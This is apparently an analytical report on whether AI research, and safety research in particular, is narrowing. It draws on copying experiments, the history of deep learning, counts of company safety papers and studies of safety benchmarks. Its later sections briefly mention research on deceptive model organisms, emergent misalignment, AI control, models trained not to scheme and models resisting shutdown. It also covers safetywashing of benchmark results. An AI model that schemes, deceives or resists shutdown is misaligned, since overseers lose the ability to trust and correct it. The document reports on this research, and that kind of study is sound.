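
The open group produced the best program with far less work. Fewer of its members took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the secret group. Of its 33 participants, 30 looked at each other's earlier submissions, about 34 each. The open group's median score was slightly lower than the secret group's, so the gains went to the people at the top. In Louis and Dubova's simulation, by contrast, strong success bias improved the worst theories and harmed the best. One likely reason for the difference is that the TopCoder scores measured exactly what the contest rewarded, so a participant who copied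 the leader started from the best program.

Three experts checked each submission for ten basic techniques, such as comparing sequences by how often short chunks occur in them. Each combination of techniques counted as one approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the secret group, and its submissions were more concentrated on the popular ones. Boudreau and Lakhani's concentration figures give an effective number of approaches of 6.7 in the open group and 10.1 in the secret group.

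Some of that difference could arise because the open group submitted less. A smaller sample usually contains fewer types, and Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort probably contributed. But the effective number is not very sensitive to sample size. A random draw of 99 of the secret group's 319 submissions would have an effective number of about 9.5, still well above 6.7. The open group also had 13 fewer active members, which may explain more of the gap than the smaller number of submissions does, because people tend to stay with an approach they know.

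The experiment had only one group of each kind, so an unusual participant or a lucky early idea could have shaped a whole group's results. The mixed group came between the other two on participation, approaches and best score, which eases this concern somewhat. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness generally gives better results. They suggest that on a more rugged landscape, early openness could lead everyone to settle on an inferior approach.

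### When separate groups find more

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Each player had 72 attempts and earned money according to their total score. Two of the 56 possible starting combinations unlocked a new ingredient, and each of these opened a separate path, A or B, of further discoveries. Players did not know that after the third discovery on one path, they could advance only by combining it with the third discovery on the other.

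In 12 of the groups, all six players saw everyone's results after every attempt. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

The fully connected groups did better at first. Ten of the 12 reached the third discovery on one path, but none reached it on both. When someone found a useful new ingredient, the others adopted it within two attempts in almost 70% of cases. From then on, anyone who tried the other path would have earned less for several rounds, so nobody had a reason to explore it. On average, these groups found their best remedy after 35 attempts, about halfway through.

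Seven of the 12 partly connected groups made both third discoveries, and all seven then combined them. Separation didn't guarantee success. In three of the groups that failed, all the pairs had followed the same path, so they had nothing to combine. Derex and Boyd also describe two groups in which pairs started on different paths but all moved to the same one after the visits began.

The mixed group in the TopCoder experiment had a similar schedule, with isolation in the first half and open exchange in the second, but its best program was worse than the open group's. This may be because the task had no rule that forced people to combine two separate lines of work. There was only one mixed group, so the result could also be due to chance.

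### When well-connected groups do better

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite result from Derex and Boyd. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched for the most rewarding spot on a map. The map had several peaks, which should have favoured networks that spread information slowly, but groups whose networks spread it quickly did better.

In the map task, a player could jump from any spot to any other, so a group stuck on a low peak could escape with one lucky guess. Once somebody had found the highest peak, the group benefited most if everyone else heard about it quickly. In the remedy task, a player could reach the best remedies only through a series of earlier discoveries, and a group needed two such series. The group therefore benefited from having people who had kept working on the less popular path, even though their scores were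 lower for a while.

The way people copied may also have differed. Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation produced both results on the same landscape by changing only the copying rule, and they think the players in the map task behaved more like conformists. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the other rule in 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical problems and adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Slow networks consistently led to better solutions. That work is closer to AI research than searching a map is, and AI labs presumably also switch to a rival's method only when they think it is an improvement.

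Safety research could resemble either task. If one method is enough and researchers can reach it from any starting point, fast copying does little harm. If a safe system will need several methods that each take years to develop, such as a training method and a way to inspect what the training did, then a field in which everyone switches to the first method that shows results may never develop the others.

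### How far AI labs resemble the contestants

Like these groups, AI labs can see one another's results, since public leaderboards rank AI models by test score, and can reuse many of one another's methods from published papers and code. In the MATLAB contests, these conditions were enough to make copying the leader the usual strategy, even though the prize was only a T-shirt. Labs compete for customers and investment, so they have a stronger reason to avoid risky new approaches.

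AI labs' projects last much longer than contest entries. A MATLAB contest participant whose new approach failed lost a few days, while a lab whose research programme fails can lose a year of its best people's time. Labs should therefore be even more likely than contestants to tweak existing work instead of trying something new.

Labs also keep secrets. A company may announce a test score but withhold the data and training details behind it. For that method, its rivals are then in the position of TopCoder's secret group, whose participants knew exactly how far behind they were but had to work out their own improvements, and tried more approaches. The same secrecy would mean that labs repeat each other's mistakes and cannot build on each other's work the way the open group did.

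The largest difference from safety research is that the score was the goal in each of these contests and games, so whoever came top had succeeded. *Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group* describes a game in which the experimenters sometimes hid the scores of other players' solutions. Players then searched more widely, but also more randomly, and found worse solutions. When they could see the scores, players and groups that imitated more did better. Neither condition matches the situation of labs comparing safety methods, which can see scores but can't be sure that the scores reflect safety.

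## How deep learning displaced other methods in AI research

AI researchers have competed for public scores for more than thirty years. In that time, deep learning has displaced most competing methods. Deep learning means training artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple connected units, on large amounts of data. Its rise is the best-documented case of narrowing in AI research.

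Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 research papers to reconstruct how deep learning displaced other methods in AI research. They divide this history into three periods: symbolic AI from the mid-1950s to 1987, benchmarking from 1987 to 2011, and deep learning from 2012 to 2021, when their account ends.

### Rival schools without a common test

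The researchers who founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956 wanted to build machines that could think, but they disagreed about what thinking was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate the way people solve problems. John McCarthy relied on formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to come from many limited modules working together. Most of them agreed that a thinking machine would manipulate symbols step by step. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, preferred networks loosely modelled on the brain.

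Nobody had a way to settle these disputes. Each school demonstrated its programs on toy problems such as small puzzles, and success on these rarely carried over to harder problems. The main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a few elite universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, the managers relied on speakers' body language and nervousness instead.

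The field therefore had a wide variety of methods but almost no visible benefit from it. A team that wanted to copy the most successful method could not have known which one to choose. These schools had the diversity that Zollman recommended but lacked the tests that make such diversity useful.

In the late 1970s companies began to invest heavily in expert systems, which draw conclusions from if-then rules that people write by hand. The rules never covered enough cases. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because none of its rules excluded that diagnosis for men. When the market collapsed in the late 1980s, most of the research money disappeared too.

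### One score for everybody

DARPA then tried a different way of funding speech recognition. Allen Sears, one of its managers, proposed a competition in which each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Researchers now call this benchmarking. Like TopCoder's open group, it combined a public score with open methods.

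In the first competition, in 1987, a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies. The BBN program used statistics learned from examples to work out which words had probably produced a given series of sounds. Linguists had dismissed the technique as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. The next year five more teams entered, and it won by a wide margin.

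Other parts of the field took up the practice. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits David Aha, then a graduate student, with putting a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Researchers split a dataset in two, trained their programs on one part and ranked them by their results on the other. Koch and Peterson report that a record score eventually became almost a requirement for publishing at the main machine learning conferences.

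Anyone can see from a paper's score that it has beaten the record, even if they can't judge the method behind it. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch estimates that, for some tasks, perhaps five graduate students could assess a new paper in detail.

Scores also make copying safe. A researcher who slightly improves the current best method has a good chance of setting a new record, while one who starts from a different idea must first catch up with years of other people's tuning. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives machine translation as an example. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but older statistical systems outperformed them until about 2014, when better computers, data and training methods made neural systems competitive.

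Even so, benchmarking did not produce a monoculture in its first 25 years. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, were popular in the early 1990s. Support vector machines, which separate two categories by the widest possible gap, took over in the mid-1990s, and some Bayesian methods, which reason with probabilities, rivalled them in the 2000s. With the data and computers of the time, all these methods got similar scores, so s in the formula for payoff-biased copying was close to zero.

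Researchers could then choose between methods on other grounds, such as whether people could understand a program's decisions. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that needed few examples could stand out on such a graph even if its final accuracy was ordinary.

### What changed in 2012

ImageNet was a collection of 1.3 million photographs labelled with the objects in them, far larger than anything academic researchers had used before. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000.

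According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most machine learning researchers had not expected this and had considered deep networks impractical to run and theoretically inelegant. The next year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning.

Koch and Peterson measured the shift by searching papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five families of methods. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013. Work on the other families continued at about the same rate as before, but its share shrank because the field was growing so fast.

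Suppose five approaches each produce 100 papers a year, and one of them grows to 1,600 while the others stay at 100. The effective number of approaches drops from 5 to about 1.5, although none of them produces fewer papers than before. Such a field still has specialists in the older methods, so it can change direction more easily than one in which they have all left. Keyword counts are a rough guide to effort, since a paper that mentions an older method only for comparison may count towards it.

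Deep learning also became narrower. Researchers tried a range of network designs between 2012 and 2017, when a team at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Koch and Peterson find essentially no major new designs between 2017 and 2021. Researchers could get better scores by making networks bigger and feeding them more data, which was expensive but predictable. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from this might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed".

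Companies could afford deep learning research. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. The companies also had more data than any university.

A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarking and deep learning strengthened each other. Large networks did very well on accuracy, which the benchmarks measured. They were also so hard to understand that reviewers struggled to assess them in any other way, which made the scores matter even more.

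### The hardware lottery

Deep learning may have displaced other methods more because of computer chips than because of copying. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips, developed for video games, could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which is what neural networks require. Koch and Peterson note that the rival methods could not make the same use of these chips or of very large datasets.

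Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name to describe an idea succeeding because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, apply the argument to deep learning. Many of its main concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but nobody could use them on a large scale until the 2010s. Once deep learning was ahead, it attracted money for more data and better equipment, which put it further ahead.

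Hardware can also influence which methods researchers pursue after one has become dominant. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around Transformers could lead researchers to neglect other kinds of language model that might be better in the long term but run slowly on those chips.

Hooker's argument explains the long wait before 2012 better than copying does. Researchers had known how to train multi-layer networks since the 1980s, and copying one another more would not have given them faster computers. Copying is more useful for explaining why research on neural networks took off only after a public victory, when graphics chips had been an option for five years. Large labelled datasets were also new, so some of that delay had a practical cause. The chips probably determined which method won, and the public result then led other researchers to adopt it.

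### How neural networks survived

The graphics chips were useful to AI research only because some researchers had kept working on neural networks, which the field had nearly abandoned twice.

Rosenblatt's network, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a scathing book that proved a perceptron could not solve some simple problems. The standard example is a perceptron that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each weight must then exceed the threshold by itself. The threshold can't be below zero, or the perceptron would switch on with no input. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

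Interest in neural networks collapsed after the book came out. A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can solve the problem, but researchers needed a practical way to train one. They found it in backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to the network's error and adjusts the connection accordingly.

Lotfi and colleagues trace the origins of backpropagation to people outside AI. The mathematics appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis on errors in numerical calculation, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos, who worked in the behavioural sciences and was trying to forecast politics, applied similar techniques to training neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986.

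Neural networks fell out of fashion again in the late 1990s. Training one took repeated attempts and a lot of tuning, and support vector machines got better scores. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network for handling sequences such as speech. It got little attention for about a decade but later powered voice assistants.

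These groups survived partly because they didn't depend on a single community's approval. Psychologists and neuroscientists cared about neural networks as models of the brain, regardless of their accuracy. The conference now called NeurIPS began as a meeting place for these researchers, along with physicists and computer scientists. Bell Labs, an industrial laboratory, employed some of the pioneers of convolutional networks, the type that includes LeNet and AlexNet. Machine learning researchers also still gave credit for things other than accuracy. Supporters of neural networks could cite a proof that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function.

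The groups working on deep learning were so small that the effective number of approaches in AI research would hardly have changed if they had stopped, but the field would have lost the method that later became dominant.

The history doesn't show how often unfashionable ideas would succeed if funders kept them alive, so it doesn't justify funding all of them. Lotfi and colleagues concede that all their examples eventually succeeded. People don't write histories of neglected ideas that stayed neglected, and presumably most of those ideas deserved to be neglected.

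### Topics and datasets

If deep learning crowded out other methods, one might expect AI papers to have become less varied. Klinger and colleagues checked this using papers posted online up to August 2020. A program sorted the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. One of their measures of variety used the sum of squared shares, as the effective number does, and another also accounted for how different the topics were from one another.

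On both measures, the variety of topics rose sharply after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Koch and Peterson date the loss of variety to the same years, but the two findings can both be true because many of the topics were uses of AI, such as reading MRI scans or choosing advertisements. When researchers apply one method to many new problems, the variety of topics rises while the variety of methods falls. The variety of methods matters more for safety research, because ten applications of the same method may all share its flaws.

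Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company author with papers that had none. In random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, the company papers covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies concentrated on areas such as online recommendations, computer vision and chips, while universities did more work on health, law and ethics.

The gap between companies and other organisations was less clear in a comparison of 188 individual organisations that allowed for how much each one published. In most versions of that analysis, it was small enough to be due to chance. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft, though these estimates are very uncertain. Being close to the leaders may narrow a group's research as much as being a business does.

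Researchers also converged on the same tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined which datasets researchers used in 133 areas of machine learning, such as face recognition. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. It is 0 when researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. If one of an area's four datasets accounts for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each, the Gini coefficient is 0.60 with the study's correction for small samples.

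That was also the median across areas in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the Gini coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses, and the Gini coefficient for institutions had passed 0.80.

A rising Gini coefficient doesn't always mean that researchers are using fewer datasets. If an area has three datasets, each used 30 times, the coefficient is 0. If three new datasets appear and each is used once, the coefficient rises to 0.56, even though the effective number of datasets also rises slightly, from 3 to 3.2. This could explain part of the trend, since Koch and colleagues found that researchers kept creating new datasets that few others adopted.

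They also found that researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their programs on datasets made for that purpose. Koch told AIhub that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but need a widely recognised one for others to take their work seriously. Choosing a dataset for its popularity is closer to conformist copying than to payoff-biased copying.

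Koch (2023) found in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* that eight datasets made up 72.3% of dataset uses in face recognition. The creators of two of the eight withdrew them because they included people's faces without consent, but other researchers kept using them. Koch stresses that the study measured concentration and did not show that this concentration had distorted progress or harmed anyone.

### The case for convergence

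Koch and Peterson criticize the narrowing of AI research in many ways, but they conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers accepted outside goals and simple scores, and largely because they did. They think nobody can say whether a monoculture is better or worse for science overall.

Protein folding shows what a good benchmark can do. Every two years, structural biologists held a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind entered twice with its deep learning system AlphaFold and effectively solved the prediction problem. The work led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold's second version drew on network designs that researchers first developed for translating languages. When a whole field uses similar methods, an advance in one area can quickly help in another.

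Progress has also continued since the period Koch and Peterson cover. By mid-2026, according to Lotfi and colleagues, AI systems had come close to the maximum score on most leading benchmarks. The field would probably have reached those scores much later if it had spread its people and money evenly over five families of methods.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks but still defends their record: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because people who repeatedly see their results on one test will overfit to it. Machine learning researchers instead put the test data online and used them thousands of times.

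A program's accuracy often differed between similar datasets, but programs that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main network designs on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is strong evidence that researchers who copied the leader were usually copying a better method, unlike the scientists with the largest networks in Louis and Dubova's simulation. Convergence in image recognition did little harm because the payoff researchers could see matched what they wanted fairly well.

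Hardt is less confident about benchmarks for language models. Companies train these models on much of the internet, so the training data may include questions similar to those on the test, and a worse model can score higher because it was trained on more of them. Many benchmarks now combine scores from dozens of tasks, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change how the best models rank. Researchers are also running out of people with enough knowledge to mark the strongest models' answers.

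*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that the creators of many prominent benchmarks claim to measure general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. It concluded that these benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that a single score doesn't show why a method works. If a team changes several things at once, some may help and others may hurt, and the score won't show which. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers state what an idea predicts about a model's behaviour and then design a small experiment to test it. Groups without much computing power could also run such experiments.

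### When a mistaken bet stays hidden

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks worked well for making AI more capable, but doubt that they will work as well for making it safe. Researchers can score a capability test against facts, such as whether a photograph contains a bird, but to score a safety test, people must first agree on standards for what is safe or in line with human values. Researchers also have decades of evidence that better scores on capability tests go with real progress, but no such record for safety tests.

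Some safety questions do have factual answers, such as whether a model helped a criminal break into a bank's computers. But researchers can't wait for many such cases to find out which safety method prevents them.

In the 2000s, most machine learning researchers doubted that neural networks were worth pursuing. A public competition, the 2012 ImageNet challenge, showed that they were wrong, and many changed course within about a year. The mistake had delayed the field somewhat. If AI labs choose the wrong safety method, however, it may keep scoring well on every test they have, and an accident could be the first clear sign that the method doesn't work.

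Neural networks were out of fashion for years, but their supporters could win over other researchers as soon as their programs got better results. A small group with a better safety method might have no competition in which to show that it is better.

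## What the leading companies publish and which safety tests they share

Knowing how many people work on each approach, and how that has changed, would help show whether AI safety research is narrowing. Companies don't publish these figures, so some researchers have counted papers and citations instead. Others have studied the tests companies use to compare safety methods, since a shared test influences which methods look worth copying.

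### Eighty papers in eleven categories

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected technical papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best-fitting of 11 categories. They also forecast how much attention companies would give each category in the following years.

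| Category | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Stays large |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 19 | Stays large |
| Robustness | 10 | Stays large |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays large |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Grows |
| Honest AI | 3 | Grows |
| Safety by design | 2 | Stays small |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Grows |
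| Model organisms (models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them) | 1 | Stays small |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Stays small |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims) | 0 | Grows |

With counts instead of shares, the effective number of approaches is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared counts:

80² / (31² + 19² + 10² + 9² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = 6,400 / 1,530 ≈ 4.2

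The papers were as concentrated as if the companies had split them evenly among about four approaches. The equivalent number based on Shannon entropy, which gives more weight to small categories, is about 5.5. Human feedback alone accounts for 961 of the 1,530 papers.

These figures combine three companies that did not all work on the same things. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers. (Their final total for the category is 19, so the 17 may come from an earlier count.) They suggest that Anthropic's interest in interpretability may come from its own history and values rather than incentives all AI companies share.

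In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post named after the institute that published the study, Google DeepMind's Arthur Conmy estimated that the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability work. Conmy listed three missing papers, two blog posts similar to ones the study had counted for Anthropic, and two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition. Conmy also found wrong labels in a file on the project's website. Delaney replied that a language model had assigned those labels and that the team had since corrected them. The missing papers had no search terms in their titles and no link on the company's website, and Delaney accepted that missing such papers was a limitation of the method.

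Adding all seven items would lower the effective number only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.1. It would change the comparison between companies more, because Anthropic would then have written less than half of the interpretability work.

The boundaries between categories matter much more. Conmy complained that "enhancing human feedback" covered almost any paper about aligning a model after its initial training. The category includes both ordinary preference training and debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. These methods might well fail under different conditions. Splitting the category into groups of 16 and 15 papers would raise the effective number to 6.1.

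The count also leaves out research the companies did not publish. Delaney and colleagues think this omission affects robustness most, because a paper on how to resist attacks can help attackers. Multi-agent safety has no papers in the table, yet Google DeepMind has a team that studies how AI systems interact, and some of its work on cooperation fell outside the search terms. The count also gives a short technical note the same weight as two years of work by a large team.

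### How the forecasts turned out

Delaney and colleagues based their forecasts on whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Work on human feedback does all three. It makes chatbots less likely to insult people or advise them on crimes, and much better at following instructions. Safety by design could mean replacing deep learning with something easier to verify, which would not improve current products.

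They expected companies to avoid model organisms. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model might alarm the public and give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules. It could also be in a worse legal position after an accident because it had known about the danger. They acknowledged that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered this work, might continue anyway.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual guide to who is working on what, gives some idea of what happened next. It has about 800 links. The reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the work covered, and they spent only about two hours on each entry.

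The forecast for model organisms was largely wrong. Anthropic did continue this work, and in 2025 its researchers tested lie-detection techniques on a varied set of dishonest models. OpenAI also studied a related topic, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. Arb Research calls this a new research agenda and lists 17 papers and posts on it, including one from OpenAI.

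Research on control grew, as Delaney and colleagues had forecast. They knew of only one paper explicitly about control, which came from outside the three companies, and they expected companies to become interested if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. By 2025, Anthropic had a control team and Google DeepMind had a group covering control. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on the subject from across the field.

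If the companies began studying control and emergent misalignment because of other people's results, copying made each company's research more varied. A large lab can hire people to work on a new method without dropping an old one.

Work on honesty also increased, much of it on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. On power-seeking, OpenAI tested ways to train models not to scheme, and Google DeepMind examined why some models resist being shut down. None of the work listed under the three companies is obviously about unlearning, multi-agent safety or safety by design. Delaney and colleagues had expected little work on the last two. The lists are only selections, so a missing topic is weak evidence that a company ignored it.

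### Many agendas, uneven staffing

Arb Research also estimates how many people, in full-time equivalents, work on some of the agendas. Iterative alignment is by far the largest. It means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs, and it includes preference training. More than 500 people work on it "in some sense", mostly in the teams that turn newly trained models into products. Another 100 or more work on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The estimates are 10 to 50 for unlearning, 5 to 50 for control, and 1 to 10 for studying whether stories about evil AI teach AI systems to behave badly.

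A field can therefore have many agendas but a low effective number. If those 500 people made up half the field, the effective number could not exceed 4, however many small agendas the other half pursued, because the square of one half is already 0.25. But many of the 500 spend much of their time making products more helpful, and how much of that counts as safety research is debatable. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies.

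This list differs too much from the 2024 count for a comparison to show that safety research had become far more varied. Delaney and colleagues counted papers from three companies, while Arb Research covers the whole field and estimates staff numbers. The 2024 count includes work against misuse, most of which the 2025 list leaves out. The 2024 count also puts each paper in one category, while the 2025 list often puts a paper under several headings. For example, an OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment also appears under the shaping of models' personalities.

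The 2025 list also divides the field into much narrower categories. Work that would have gone under human feedback in 2024 is now split among several, including changes during a model's main training run, changes after that run, written rules for models, artificial training data, better human ratings and debate.

### Citations and commercial priorities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half of the paper and its citations.

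Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. In generative AI research as a whole, the companies had fewer papers than the universities (1,527 to 3,578) but more citations (119,845 to 78,858). The effective number of institutions, out of eleven, is about 7.6 by papers and 5.9 by citations. Google DeepMind, which in this dataset includes the rest of Google, had more than a third of all citations.

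Citations are one visible reward for developing a method, and they bring prestige. Researchers who choose their reading by citation count will mostly read the work of a few companies, so those companies' choices of topic have extra influence. But Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often develop the basic concepts, which companies then apply and refine.

The companies' safety papers were mainly about alignment (making models behave as people intend) and model testing. Both topics grew quickly, while work on bias declined and became mostly a university subject. Strauss and colleagues say this broadly confirms the 2024 count of company papers, but they reused part of that count's data on Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two studies are not independent.

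They object most to the lack of research on products already in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. These figures come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which will have missed some relevant papers. The universities' 6% is also low, so working for a company isn't the only thing that keeps researchers away from these subjects.

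Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this. A company that studies how its own chatbot manipulates customers may produce evidence for a lawsuit. Outside researchers have little to lose but can't see the records of how people use the product. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks from the models themselves. Either could lead companies to study the same topics without copying each other.

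### Safety tests that track general ability

Companies that work on different methods may still judge them by the same tests. If a test measures something other than safety, copying the methods that score well will spread ones that don't make AI safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety tests measure anything apart from how capable a model is. They collected several dozen language models' scores on 12 ability tests, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They then gave each model a single "capabilities score", using the weighted combination of test scores that varied most from model to model. Among chat models, the capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores on the 12 tests.

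Next they ranked the chat models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. Where necessary, they reversed the safety test scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
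|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | 89% |
| ETHICS | Grasp of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Absence of social bias | −37% |
| TAP | Resisting prompts designed to trick the model | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
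| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, math scores on the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 82%. Some of the safety tests correlated with the capabilities score at least as strongly as the ability tests did with each other, which was 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests are closely tied to general ability or to the computing power used in training. A company could improve its results on those tests just by building a bigger model and then advertise the gain as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

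One of their examples concerns calibration, which is whether a model is as sure of its answers as it should be. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model scores much better. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure that keeps only the calibration part.

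This makes it hard to know what to copy. Suppose a company releases a larger model, trained with a new safety method, and its TruthfulQA score goes up. Rivals can't tell from the score whether the method or the extra size raised it. They could tell if the company had compared models that were identical except for the method. But Ren and colleagues doubt that rules calling for such comparisons would work, because researchers tend to forget such rules once a test becomes popular.

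A test that tracks ability can still measure something useful. People are better off with a medical chatbot that doesn't repeat myths, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that the problems such tests measure will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't. They also warn that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

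### Different tests under the same name

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis with 53 models and 56 tests, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the tests by what their creators said they measured, then checked whether tests in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. Ability tests generally did, but safety tests often didn't, and some pairs with the same label were negatively correlated. The pattern was the same for models from before and after October 2024.

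Low agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several separate problems, and a model can have one without the others. If so, a company that reports a single bias test reveals little about bias in general. According to Desai and colleagues, many recent company releases report only one bias test, accuracy on BBQ.

One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or just bad at reasoning. Across models, BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

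Ren and colleagues had found part of this problem two years earlier. For comparison, BBQ's creators included some questions whose text does contain the answer. Scores on those questions had a 77% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still presented them as a measure of safety. The companies seem to have settled on a bias test that mostly rewards better reasoning, which they would be improving anyway.

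Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. In some, an AI judge graded free-form answers, and the rest used multiple choice or exact matching. Whether two tests both used an AI judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

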